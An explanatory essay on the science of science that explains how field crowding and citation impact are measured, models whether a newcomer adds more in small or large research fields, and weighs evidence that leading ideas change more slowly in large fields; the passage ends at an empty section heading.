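# Crowded and neglected research fields: what the science of science shows about impact

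## How are the crowding of a field and the impact of research measured?

The science of science is the study of research itself, using large records of papers, citations, grants and careers. Economists, sociologists and physicists all work on it. One question they study is whether a researcher starting a project will have more impact in a busy topic, with plenty of colleagues and readers, or in a nearly empty one. Answering it with data requires measuring both how crowded a topic is and how much impact a piece of work has. In most of the evidence, both measures come from counts of papers and of the references between them.

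### From papers to fields

A citation database lists papers and the references in each. A paper receives one citation for each later paper that includes it in its references. Web of Science and Scopus are the two big subscription databases, and OpenAlex is an open one.

Researchers usually sort papers into fields by journal, as Waltman (2015) describes in *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators*. Web of Science has about 250 subject categories, such as oncology or mathematics, and each paper gets the categories of its journal. The standard measure of crowding is field size, which Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, define as the number of papers published in a field in a given year. They computed it for 241 Web of Science subjects between 1960 and 2014, using about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations. In their study, a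 small field has around 1,000 papers a year and a very large one 100,000.

This measure counts papers, so a field looks more crowded if its members simply publish more often. It is also coarse, and Chu and Evans acknowledge that progress may now happen at a finer level than their subjects. OpenAlex sorts papers more finely, using each paper's title, abstract, source and references to pick one main topic out of 4,516. This finer sorting is less reliable. According to *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall* (2024), OpenAlex's own tests put the accuracy of the top choice at 72 per cent when all the information about a paper is available, and at 53 per cent on average. *OpenAlex* (2025) describes one error, an article on the regulation of animal cruelty in China whose classification includes nothing about law. Such errors probably cancel out when researchers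 compare whole disciplines, but they are a serious problem for a topic with two hundred papers, because misclassified papers from a large neighbouring topic can outnumber the papers that belong there.

### Why raw citation counts mislead

Waltman compares a biochemistry paper with 25 citations to a mathematics paper with 10. The average biochemistry paper receives about ten times as many citations as the average mathematics paper, so the mathematics paper is more highly cited relative to its field.

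Althouse, West and colleagues (2008), in *Differences in Impact Factor Across Fields and Over Time*, examined why impact factors differ between fields. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations that its papers from the previous two years receive in a given year. In 2004 it averaged 0.56 in mathematics and 4.76 in molecular and cell biology. The researchers split each field's average into four parts: the field's growth rate, the length of its reference lists, the share of its references that go to very recent papers, and the share of those that go to journals the database covers. Coverage accounted for 46 per cent of the variation between fields, reference-list length for 17 per cent, and growth for less than 5 per cent.

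A field's size alone does not change the average number of citations per paper. A crowded field has more people citing papers than an empty one, but their citations are divided among more papers.

In principle, growth does raise a field's average number of citations per paper. Althouse and colleagues show that if a field grows at a constant rate g and nothing else changes, this average is proportional to (1 + g)² / (2 + g). The expression equals 0.5 for a field that does not grow and 0.9 for one that grows by 50 per cent a year, so growth alone gives the second field's papers 80 per cent more citations. A young topic can grow that fast, but few whole disciplines do, which is probably why the effect was so small in the data.

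An older paper has had more time to collect citations, so most studies count only those that arrive within a fixed window, often five years. A window does not remove citation inflation, the growth in the number of citations produced each year as papers multiply and reference lists lengthen. Pan, Petersen and colleagues (2016), in *The Memory of Science*, found that the total supply of references doubles about every 12 years. A paper from 1965 needed 50 citations within five years to be in the top 1 per cent of its year, while a paper from 2000 needed 100. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, report that reference lists in *Nature* grew from an average of 7 per article in 1970 to 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020.

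### Field normalisation

The usual remedy is field normalisation, which compares a paper's citations only with those of papers from the same field and year. In the simplest version, one divides the paper's citations by the average for that group. Waltman gives an example with five papers:

| Paper | Citations received | Average for field and year | Normalised score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 | 4 | 3.00 |
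| B | 3 | 2 | 1.50 |
| C | 14 | 21 | 0.67 |
| D | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| E | 0 | 2 | 0.00 |

The paper with 14 citations is below average, and the one with 3 is well above it. The mean of the five scores is 1.07, slightly better than expected. But dividing the total citations by the total expected gives 30/34, or 0.88, slightly worse than expected. Specialists still disagree about which method is right, although the two give similar results for whole countries and institutions.

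A few papers receive a large share of all citations and can shift the mean considerably, so many studies count hit papers instead of averaging citations. Hit papers are the most cited in their field and year, with common cut-offs at the top 1, 5 and 10 per cent.

Normalisation gives every field an average score of one, and every field has 10 per cent of its papers in its own top 10 per cent. A thousand papers on a dead end therefore get the same average as a thousand papers on vaccines. A normalised score can show that a paper did well for its field, but not which field was the better one to be in. For the same reason, anyone who wants to compare sparse topics with popular ones has to normalise at some level above the topic, or the difference between their averages disappears. But if that level is too broad, it groups together areas with different citation rates, which is the problem normalisation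 is meant to correct. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) cites a finding that, within business and management alone, papers on management and strategy averaged nearly four times the citations of papers on public administration.

*The Limits of Citation Counts* (2017) also objects that normalised scores don't show a field's influence on other fields. When researchers in many other fields cite a field's work heavily, they raise its average citation count, and normalisation then divides by that average.

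### The disruption index

Two papers with the same number of citations can have made quite different contributions. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) compares two well-known physics papers with similar citation counts. One, by Bak and colleagues, proposed self-organised criticality, and most later researchers cite it without citing the work it drew on. The other, by Davis and colleagues, reported a Bose–Einstein condensate (a state of matter that forms near absolute zero) in sodium, and later researchers almost always cite it alongside its predecessors.

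The disruption index turns this contrast into a score. Funk and Owen-Smith introduced it in 2017 to study technological change. For a given paper, one sorts the later literature into three groups. Let n_i be the number of later papers that cite the paper and none of its references, n_j the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and n_k the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. Then

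D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

The score D runs from −1, when every later paper cites both the paper and its references, to 1, when they all cite only the paper. Suppose 30 later papers cite only the paper, 10 cite both, and 60 cite only the references. Then D = (30 − 10)/100 = 0.2.

A disruption score (D) that looks modest can be very high relative to other papers' scores. *A proposal to improve the calculation of the disruption index* (2024) points out that n_k tends to be very large in practice, which pushes most scores close to zero. In Chu and Evans's data, a score of 0.0256 was enough to put a paper in the top 5 per cent. Researchers therefore often convert scores to percentiles, as *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) does within each year. Petersen and colleagues object that because scores are packed so tightly, a tiny change in D produces a large jump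 in rank.

The index is also sensitive to what a paper cites. Suppose the paper in the same example had one more reference, to a famous paper. Of the 30 later papers that had cited only the original paper, 15 also cite the famous one, and another 900 papers cite the famous one but not the original. Now n_i is 15, n_j is 25 and n_k is 960, so D = −10/1,000 = −0.01. The score has gone from very disruptive to slightly negative, although the work and its readers haven't changed.

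Researchers disagree about how much this distorts real comparisons. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, find in 47 million papers that the average score drops steeply as reference lists lengthen, turns negative at about 11 references, and flattens out near zero after about 30. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, reply that they see no consistent trend with list length among 9.4 million journal articles once they hold team size fixed. As a matter of arithmetic, though, an extra reference can only move papers from n_i to n_j or add papers to n_k, so a comparison that holds the length of reference lists constant deserves more trust than one that doesn't. Field size also calls for some caution, because many papers cite the standard references of a large field, and these all count toward n_k.

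Important work can have a low score. Lin and colleagues calculated D for 511 papers that won Nobel Prizes and found that 21 per cent had negative scores. The sodium paper, which scores −0.55, is one of the prize-winners. In *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) interpret the index more narrowly, as mainly capturing whether a paper has displaced its single most-cited reference. On this reading, the index is useful but falls well short of measuring how innovative a paper was.

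A separate family of measures assesses novelty by how unusual a paper's combination of earlier sources is. Researchers disagree about whether science as a whole has become less disruptive. In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) list 105 studies on the question.

### Average, marginal and counterfactual impact

Citation counts and disruption scores measure the attention that finished work has received, but someone choosing a topic needs to know what their own effort would add.

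Average impact is the total value of the work in a field divided by the number of papers or researchers. Marginal impact is what one more paper or researcher adds, given the effort already under way. Suppose ten teams on a busy topic together produce 100 useful results in a decade, an average of ten each. If an eleventh team raises the total to 102, its marginal impact is two. On a quiet topic, one team produces four results and a second raises the total to eight. The average there is only four, but the second team's marginal impact is also four, twice that of the eleventh team on the busy topic. These numbers are invented, and real fields could easily show the opposite pattern if newcomers gain a lot from colleagues and shared tools. The example shows only that a high average doesn't prove a high marginal impact, and citation studies most often report averages.

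Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. It is usually impossible to observe, but structural biology offers an unusually good view of it. Scientists deposit the three-dimensional structures of proteins in the Protein Data Bank before publication, and a deposit usually stays hidden for two to six months. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which separate teams had deposited the same structure before either could see the other's.

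Papers that lose a race to publish a structure get 21 per cent fewer citations on average, so if the winning paper gets 100, the losing one might get 79. By the usual measures, the winning paper is a success. But if the losing team was three weeks behind, it would have published the same structure three weeks later had the winning team never existed. The winner's counterfactual impact is therefore roughly a three-week head start, which its citation count doesn't measure.

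Credit, the recognition a researcher gets from colleagues, is different again. In the races Hill and Stein studied, a team from a well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one took 65 per cent of the two papers' combined citations, while an obscure team that beat a well-known one took only 46 per cent. Both teams in each race made the same discovery, so the split depended on who the teams were as well as on who finished first.

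Only about 5 per cent of the projects in the sample were in close races. For the rest, no rival had a finished structure waiting, although some may have had a half-finished one, and without the project the structure could have arrived months or many years later. Citation counts can also understate impact. A paper with ten citations may have a large counterfactual impact if nobody else would have worked on its problem for two decades.

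### Neglectedness and alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Many of its early funders and researchers came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money or working time does the most good. The movement's standard criteria for choosing a problem are how large, how tractable and how neglected it is. The argument for favoring neglected problems is that where few people are working, the next grant or researcher probably adds more (marginal impact), and someone else is less likely to have done the same work anyway (counterfactual impact).

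A neglected topic here is one that receives little research effort relative to its importance. Field size measures at most the effort, and even that is hard to estimate for alignment from the standard databases. The nearest Web of Science subject is the whole of "Computer Science, Artificial Intelligence", and Wu, Wang and Evans warn that their Web of Science data include only journal articles, while computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences. None of the databases records importance. A low paper count can mean either that everyone has overlooked a topic or that the people who tried it found nothing.

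## Why might one more researcher achieve more in a small field?

The case for small fields rests on diminishing returns. If researchers do the easiest and most useful work first, a newcomer to a field with few people has better work to choose from. The size of this advantage depends on how returns change as a field grows, and under some plausible patterns the newcomer would add more in the bigger field.

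### Logarithmic returns

A common assumption is that progress grows with the logarithm of effort. Every doubling of effort produces the same amount of progress, so going from 20 researcher-years to 40 achieves as much as going from 200 to 400. Progress is k ln(E), where E is the effort so far and k reflects how much progress is possible in the field. One more researcher-year adds about k/E, so if two fields have the same k, a newcomer adds ten times as much in a field with 20 researcher-years of past work as in one with 200.

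The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a law of this kind for science in his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher* explains that he took knowledge to be the logarithm of the available information, so exponential growth in information brings only linear growth in knowledge.

In *Areas of endeavour*, an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect logarithmic returns. He considers a field with many separate problems, whose difficulties range fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, and where hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones. For example, ten problems might take about one researcher-year each, ten about 10, and ten about 100. If researchers start with the easiest, the first ten take about 10 researcher-years in total, the next ten about 100 and the last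 ten about 1,000. Each batch brings about the same benefit but takes ten times as much effort as the one before, which is a logarithmic return.

Researchers often can't tell in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also tried a spreadsheet model of a field that works on all its problems at once. The model had 100 problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last. As total effort rose from 200 units to 1,000, the return to extra effort fell by a factor of about four, compared with five if returns were logarithmic. From 1,000 to 2,000 units, it fell by a factor of only 1.4, compared with two for logarithmic returns, because few problems were left and each got more attention.

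Extra work on a single problem of unknown difficulty also has diminishing returns. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, an earlier essay in the same series, assumes complete ignorance about the scale of the difficulty. In its model, the next doubling of effort has the same chance of success however much effort has already failed. One more researcher-year is therefore much less likely to solve the problem after 200 researcher-years of failed work than after 20.

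*better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that low-hanging-fruit models of this sort largely assume their conclusion. The objection seems fair, because Cotton-Barratt's model produces a logarithm by assuming that difficulties range evenly over orders of magnitude. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* provides some independent support. It tested Rescher's law on data about 19th-century mathematics and physics and found that the law held except in the early phases of the two disciplines. Cotton-Barratt also warns that the logarithmic approximation can break down near the beginning of a field. This exception is awkward because many small fields are young.

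The tenfold advantage also assumes that headcount measures E, but E is the effort accumulated so far. A field of 20 people that has existed for 50 years has accumulated 1,000 researcher-years, and so has a field of 200 that is five years old. Under the logarithmic law, a newcomer would have no advantage in the smaller of these two fields. The tenfold advantage also disappears if k is ten times as large in the big field, which might be why so many people work there.

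### Independent attempts at the same problem

Crowding can also waste effort through duplication. Suppose each team working on a problem has an independent chance p of solving it, and only the first solution has any value. A team that joins n others makes a difference only if it succeeds and all the others fail, so it adds p(1 − p)^n to the chance of a solution. If p is 0.1, a team adds 0.081 when it joins 2 others and 0.012 when it joins 20.

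The penalty for joining a crowded field nearly vanishes when the problem is very hard, because teams that almost always fail rarely duplicate each other's successes. With p = 0.001, a newcomer adds 0.00100 to the chance that someone solves the problem if two other teams are working on it, and 0.00098 if twenty are.

Here n is the number of teams on the same problem, which may have little to do with the size of the field. A field of 10,000 people can have one or two teams on each problem. Close races were rare even among the protein structures that Hill and Stein studied. Methods matter too, because if twenty teams all rely on one that can't work, they will all fail, and a newcomer with a different method adds more than the formula gives.

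The assumption that later solutions are worthless is also questionable. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) cites evidence on how often published findings fail to replicate. If the first result may well be wrong, a second team that reaches it independently has done something useful.

### Why researchers crowd

Even if duplication wastes effort, researchers may not spread out by themselves. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines a community of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work. If each chemist picks the more promising method, nobody builds models, and the community fails when only model building would have worked.

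Kitcher then supposes that the chemists care only about winning a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance at it. As more people join the better method, each person's chance falls, until the neglected method offers better odds. In the simplest version, a method with n workers succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is now the method's chance of success with unlimited workers and k is how quickly the probability approaches p as workers join.

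Suppose there are 20 chemists, k = 0.5, and p is 0.6 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building. The best split is 11 on crystallography and 9 on model-building, which gives a 0.89 chance of finding the structure. Chemists who are seeking the prize settle at 14 and 6, with a chance of 0.88. If all 20 choose crystallography, the chance is only 0.60. Seeking the prize therefore leads some chemists to choose model-building, though fewer than would be best.

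Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses a similar argument to defend science's custom of giving the credit to whoever is first. Strevens argues that this rule is especially good at distributing researchers efficiently when later successes bring little extra benefit. Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, later examined how the rule might fail to distribute them efficiently.

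In a simple example of how this could happen, ten researchers each choose between a problem worth 100 and one worth 40. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, and researchers on the same problem split its expected value equally as credit.

| Researchers on the 100 problem | Researchers on the 40 problem | Total expected value | Credit for each on the 100 problem | Credit for each on the 40 problem |
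| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 89.3 | 8.93 | – |
| 9 | 1 | 94.6 | 9.62 | 8.00 |
| 8 | 2 | 97.6 | 10.40 | 7.20 |
| 7 | 3 | 98.5 | 11.29 | 6.51 |
| 6 | 4 | 97.4 | 12.30 | 5.90 |

All ten choose the problem worth 100. If one of them left, that person's credit would drop from 8.93 to 8.00, even though the move would raise the total by 5.3. The tenth researcher adds only 2.7 to the expected value, and the rest of their 8.93 comes from the other nine people's shares. The best split is 7 to 3, but each of the three would get little more than half as much credit as each of the seven, and any of the three would gain by switching.

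Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, prove a general version of this result for a standard model of patent races. Competing researchers crowd into "hot" areas, those with the highest expected return per researcher. In the model, the number of people on a problem rises linearly with its value above a cut-off, while the ideal number rises only with the square root of its value. Their rough calculation, which limits each researcher to one problem, finds that the ideal allocation is worth at most about 20 per cent more than the competitive one. The loss can be far larger when researchers move on to new problems after each discovery. A good problem left unsolved can still be solved later, but no single competitor gains by waiting, so they all go for the best problems too soon.

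A hot area is not necessarily important, because easy problems also offer a high return per researcher. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find that firms race towards projects that are easy but less valuable, so the neglected problems may be the slow and difficult ones. Hill and Stein, in *Race to the Bottom*, use data on races to test a model in which the most promising projects attract the most entrants.

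All of these models assume that researchers know a good deal about which problems are valuable and how likely they are to be solved, which Kitcher accepts is an idealisation. Muldoon and Weisberg argue that small changes in the assumptions overturn Kitcher's and Strevens's results, as the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes. The claim that ambition spreads researchers efficiently is therefore not very robust. The gap between what the tenth researcher adds and what they receive is a more robust result, because it depends only on shared credit and diminishing returns.

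### Critical mass and spillovers

Diminishing returns may not set in straight away. A lone researcher has nobody to check their work, no shared tools and no students to take over a project. Kitcher considers a second formula for this case, in which a method's chance of success climbs slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as more people work on it. Suppose the method needs 20 people to reach its full potential. The first person achieves 0.7 per cent of that potential and the eleventh adds 7.5 per cent, so a newcomer is about ten times as useful in a field of ten as in an empty one, whereas the logarithmic law implies that the newcomer would be more useful in the empty field.

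It also makes an empty field hard to start. One person who leaves the popular method accomplishes too little to make the move worthwhile, so a large community can get stuck on that method. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group to another one. Hopenhayn and Squintani conjecture that their result still holds with returns of this shape, but only if they set aside the coordination failures that could leave a topic with no researchers.

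In *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (2010), Kenna and Berche model a research group's quality as coming largely from interactions between its members. *Statistics of statisticians* (2011) describes how they estimated critical sizes from the UK's national assessment of university research. Average quality rises with group size up to an upper critical mass, then levels off or rises more slowly. A group below a lower critical mass is vulnerable and should try to grow. Below the upper critical mass, average quality is roughly a + bN for a group of N people, so the group's total strength is roughly aN + bN², and each new member adds more than the last.

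This is a weaker claim than the traditional one, which holds that groups below some threshold do poor work. *Academic research groups* (2015) reports that several analyses of citation counts found no evidence for such a threshold. Both claims are also about groups rather than whole fields. If a field's twenty researchers share one department, they may be well above their critical mass, but if they are spread across twenty departments, each may be working alone.

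For whole fields, the gains from being larger seem small. *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields* (2017) compares the numbers of papers and authors in physics, mathematics and economics. The number of papers per author rises very slightly as the number of authors grows, and the effect disappears if one counts authors once for each paper they sign. The number of papers is a poor measure of progress, so this is only weak evidence against increasing returns to field size.

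Spillovers could still favor a crowded field if each newcomer makes everyone else more productive. Suppose each team working on a hard problem has a 1 per cent chance of solving it, and a newcomer brings a tool that raises everyone's chance to 1.1 per cent. Joining two teams then adds 0.013 to the chance of a solution, and joining twenty adds 0.025. Without the tool, the newcomer would add slightly more in the smaller group. Few newcomers bring anything that useful, but people who build datasets, software or instruments sometimes do. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite an estimate that innovations return twice as much to society as to the innovators. That is a reason for more research in general, but it favors crowded fields only if the benefits go mainly to others in the same field.

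### Topics that are empty for a good reason

A topic may have few researchers because well-informed people judged it poor. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, even the ideal allocation assigns nobody to problems below a certain value. But competing researchers in the model set a higher cut-off, so the problems they neglect include some that deserve attention.

Under the formula for independent attempts, the twenty-first team on a problem with p = 0.1 adds 0.012 to the chance of solving it. A team working alone on an equally valuable problem adds p, which is much more if p is 0.1 and slightly less if p is 0.01. If some empty topics have p = 0.1, the rest are hopeless, and nobody can tell them apart, an empty topic is still the better choice unless more than about seven in eight are hopeless. Judging whether real neglected topics are that bad requires evidence on what researchers have left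 unstudied.

An empty topic should worry a newcomer more if people tried it and left than if they never worked on it, since failed attempts count towards E even if they never led to a paper. In the table above, none of the ten researchers works on the problem worth 40, though they all know it is exactly as solvable as the other. Their choice is best for their own credit, but the problem is still worth three people's time.

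### Falling research productivity

The best-known evidence on how returns change as researchers are added comes from economics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as the growth rate of an output divided by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity has halved about every 13 years since the 1930s. The density of computer chips kept doubling every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Research productivity also fell in most of the paper's measures for crop yields and medical research.

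The chip record fits a logarithm fairly well if one measures progress in doublings. Over the period, effort doubled about four times and density doubled about 21 times, or roughly five doublings of density for each doubling of effort. Measured in transistors per chip, though, output rose more than a millionfold for 18 times the effort. Whether returns diminished therefore depends on which measure one cares about. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

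Others dispute the explanation. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input have risen. On their account, firms find ideas as easily as before, but the part of their growth that patents don't explain has declined. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, attribute much of the fall in productivity to lower average ability among researchers as the profession expanded. If they are right, much of the decline comes from who joined and is a poor guide to what a given person would achieve.

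Even a real decline over time within a field would not show that a newcomer adds less in a large field than in a small one. Chip research was harder in 2014 than in 1971 because people had already found the easier improvements, and it would have been harder for a lone researcher too. In their main calculations, Bloom and colleagues assume that doubling the number of researchers in a given year doubles that year's ideas, which rules out any crowding effect. As a check, they let output grow with the number of researchers to the power of 3/4. With that exponent, a newcomer to a field of 200 adds 56 per cent as much as a newcomer to an otherwise identical field of 20, compared with 10 per cent under the logarithmic law.

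Fields also differ in how quickly their good problems run out. Bloom and colleagues estimate that, for each 1 per cent advance in technology, research productivity falls by 0.2 per cent in chips, 3.4 per cent in the economy as a whole and between 3.7 and 6.8 per cent in wheat. Chips had the fastest growth in research effort and the weakest diminishing returns, so a field can keep attracting people and still have plenty left to discover. In two categories of cancer research, productivity rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell, so someone who joined in 1985 probably achieved more than they would have ten years earlier.

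## Do leading ideas change more slowly in large fields?

Chu and Evans argue that as a field grows, newcomers find it harder to get their results noticed, and unnoticed results add little to the field. Each field has a canon, the small set of most-cited papers that it treats as common reference points. Chu and Evans predict that the canon changes more slowly in fields that publish more papers, even though those fields have more chances each year to improve on it. They give two reasons.

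One explanation is overload. Reviewers and readers who face more papers than they can take in judge a new paper by its relation to papers they already know. An idea that fits nothing familiar is less likely to get published, read or cited. Authors therefore present their work as an extension of well-known papers, and each new paper adds to the citations of the most-cited ones. *A simulation-based analysis of the impact of rhetorical citations in science* similarly assumes that as the number of papers grows, each scientist can still read only about as many as before, so each reads a smaller fraction of the literature and citations become more unequal.

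The other reason is that new ideas interfere with each other, which Chu and Evans explain with a sandpile model. If grains fall slowly, one at a time, the pile reaches a state where a single grain can set off an avalanche across all of it. Small slides run into each other when sand pours down quickly, and none gets far. A new idea usually spreads from paper to paper, as readers find it in reference lists. When many ideas arrive at once, they compete for the same readers before any has reached the whole field.

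### Six predictions and the evidence for them

Chu and Evans derived six predictions about large fields, and their Web of Science data fit all six. They predicted that citations go disproportionately to the papers already cited most, and that the list of most-cited papers changes little from year to year. A new paper has a smaller chance of ever joining the list, and those that do join rise suddenly instead of collecting citations gradually. A smaller share of papers disrupts earlier work, and very disruptive papers become rare.

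| Estimate | 1,000 papers a year | 10,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank correlation of the 50 most-cited papers with the next year's list | 0.25 | – | 0.74 |
| Median years for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1% | 9 | – | under 1 |
| Papers with a disruption score above 0 | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Papers in the top 5% for disruption | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |

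The rank correlation is 1 if the order of the papers stays the same from one year to the next, and about 0 if one year's order is unrelated to the next year's.

In electrical and electronic engineering, the largest subject, the top 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, 11.9 per cent at 50,000 and 16.7 per cent at 100,000. The share of the least-cited half fell from 43.7 per cent to just over 20 per cent. In fields with about 100,000 papers a year, the most-cited papers received on average as many citations as the year before, while citations to papers just below the top 1 per cent fell by about 17 per cent a year and citations to those further down fell by close to a quarter.

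Some of these estimates are weaker than others. The disruption index tends to fall as reference lists lengthen, whatever the size of the field. The figures for how long a paper takes to reach the top come from comparing subjects in a single year, 1980. Few subjects can have published 100,000 papers that year, so "under 1" is probably an extrapolation. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of size from that of discipline, since biologists are quicker than mathematicians to cite recent work in a field of any size. However, Chu and Evans report the same tendency within their ten largest subjects.

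### Field size or the passage of time?

Large fields also tend to be older, and the correlation might rise simply because fields settle down as they age. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, describe how a new field might try many directions until it finds a fruitful canon, which then attracts the people who make the field large. The stable canon would then be a cause of growth rather than a result of it.

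They cannot rule this out, but they did use a regression to separate the effect of size from that of time. It compares each subject only with itself in other years and removes changes over time that affected all subjects. With these controls, a tenfold increase in field size raises the rank correlation by 0.09, a little over a third of the increase of about 0.25 implied by the figures in the table.

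Each calendar year raises the correlation by 0.006, so a tenfold increase in size, which adds 0.09, has about the same effect as 15 years. A field that grows by 5 per cent a year needs 47 years to become ten times as large. Over that period, the passage of time would add about 0.28 to the correlation, about three times as much as the extra size.

The regression could understate the effect of size, because size usually increases over time and the method may attribute some of its effect to time. But Chu and Evans point out that the correlation between size and time is only 0.32 in biochemistry and molecular biology, where citation patterns look much the same as in other large subjects.

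They also followed individual authors in electrical engineering. When the field was ten times as large, a citation by the same author was 2.1 percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1 per cent. The size of the field when the author started publishing made little difference. So experienced researchers change what they cite as their field grows, which fits the overload account better than an explanation based on how each generation was trained. But the increase is about 6.5 points when citations are compared across all authors, so roughly two-thirds of the shift seems to come from changes in who was publishing.

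### Larger counts make steadier rankings

Rankings can also settle down in large fields simply because papers there get more citations, which makes random variation less likely to change their order. Suppose two papers average 4 and 5 citations a year, with random variation around those averages. The paper with the lower average will come out ahead in about three years out of ten. If the averages are 400 and 500, it will almost never do so. *Stochastic equations and cities* (2023) derives the general condition that a ranking is stable only if the fluctuations are small compared with the gaps between neighbouring scores.

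A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Let m be the average number of citations that a field's leading papers receive in a year, and let c be the spread in their underlying popularity as a fraction of m. If popularity never changes and citations arrive at random, the correlation between one year's counts and the next year's is

r = c²m / (1 + c²m)

c²m must be one third for r to be 0.25, and 2.85 for r to be 0.74. If c stays the same, that increase requires about nine times as many citations per leading paper. In the table, the field with the steadier canon publishes a hundred times as many papers, so its leading papers could easily have nine times the citations. This could explain the whole difference between 0.25 and 0.74 without any difference in how people read.

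The model is crude, since popularity does change and luck helps decide which 50 papers make the list. But it shows that the raw rank correlation is poor evidence of an ossified canon. The estimate of 0.09 has the same problem, because a subject's leading papers usually gain citations as the subject grows and the regression doesn't correct for this. The figures on how well papers keep their citations may be distorted too, because many of a small field's top papers in a given year are there by luck, and their counts fall back the next year.

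The fixed length of the list also complicates the comparison. Fifty papers are 5 per cent of a year's output in a field of 1,000 papers but 0.05 per cent in a field of 100,000, so a broad group of good papers is being compared with a few exceptional ones. *Systematic comparison of gender inequality in scientific rankings across disciplines* (2025), which measures turnover among the most-cited researchers, also uses the top 1, 5 and 10 per cent because growth could bias a list of fixed length. Stable top ranks are common outside science too. *Dynamics of ranking* (2021) examined 30 rankings, including some of people, animals, words and countries, and found that even those with high turnover keep the same members at the very top.

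One could test for this by randomly deleting citations in the large fields until their counts match those in the small ones, then comparing the rankings again. Researchers have done this for citation inequality, but not for the order of the top 50.

### Is attention more concentrated in large fields?

Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*, ran a simulation in which a paper in the top 1 per cent was always 64 times as likely to receive a given citation as a paper in the bottom 70 per cent. They let the numbers of papers and citations grow as they actually had between 1996 and 2014. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, fell even though that ratio stayed fixed. The distribution looked more equal because, with more citations, fewer papers had none.

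To correct for this, Kim and colleagues drew random samples of papers and citations so that every year had the same totals. Most of the apparent fall in inequality disappeared. They also cut each year's output in health, the social sciences, and mathematics and computer science to 30,000 papers and 30,000 citations. Health had published almost five times as many papers as the social sciences, but after this cut the two were about equally concentrated on most measures. This is evidence against the first of the six predictions, at least for very broad fields and for citations received within two years.

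Growth biases the Gini coefficient downward only if one counts the papers that nobody cited, as Kim and colleagues do. Chu and Evans, who found a higher coefficient in larger fields, seem to have left those papers out. In their engineering data, the least-cited half of the papers received 43.7 per cent of the citations, which is possible only if nearly every paper counted had at least one. If they did leave out uncited papers, the downward bias is no reason to think the true difference between large and small fields is even bigger than they found.

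Leaving out uncited papers can reverse the bias. Suppose half of a field's papers average 0.1 citations a year and the other half average 0.3. Hardly any paper gets more than one citation in a given year, so among papers with at least one, the more popular half averages only 10 per cent more citations than the other. If all citation rates rise tenfold, the more popular half's cited papers average twice as many citations as the other half's, although readers' preferences have not changed.

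Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, found such a reversal in real data. They measured the concentration of each year's references from 1980 to 2020. Over that period, concentration fell by 5 to 8 per cent with uncited papers included and rose by 4 to 7 per cent without them.

Judging by the engineering figures, citation rates appear to have risen a good deal. If each paper in the least-cited half had one citation, the average cited paper went from about 1.1 citations a year to nearly 2.5 as the field grew from 10,000 papers a year to 100,000. The average paper in the top 0.1 per cent, whose share of all citations rose from 1.5 to 5.7 per cent, went from about 17 citations a year to about 140. Larger citation counts therefore account for at least part of the growing inequality in Chu and Evans's data, and perhaps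 for at least part of the growing share of the top 1 per cent.

Other long-run studies disagree, probably partly because they treat uncited papers differently. *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900-2007* (2008) found that both concentration and the proportion of uncited papers were falling. *The narrowing of literature use and the restricted mobility of papers* (Varga, 2022) found that citations had been concentrating on top papers since 1970, and that a paper's past citations now predict its later popularity better than they used to. This nearly replicates Chu and Evans's account of a canon that newcomers rarely enter. However, past citations also predict popularity better when there are simply more of them.

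### Is a Web of Science subject the right unit?

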